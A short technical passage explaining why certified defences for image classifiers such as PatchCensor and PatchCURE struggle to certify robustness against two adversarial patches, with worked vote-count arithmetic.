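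A second patch makes certification much harder. PatchCensor would have to mask every pair of positions, which would take about 10,400 passes instead of 145. With strips, two 32-pixel patches can change up to 100 votes, so the winner would need a lead of more than 200 out of 224. Two 48-pixel patches would require a lead of more than 264, which is impossible with 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method they tested could certify a single image against two patches of that size.
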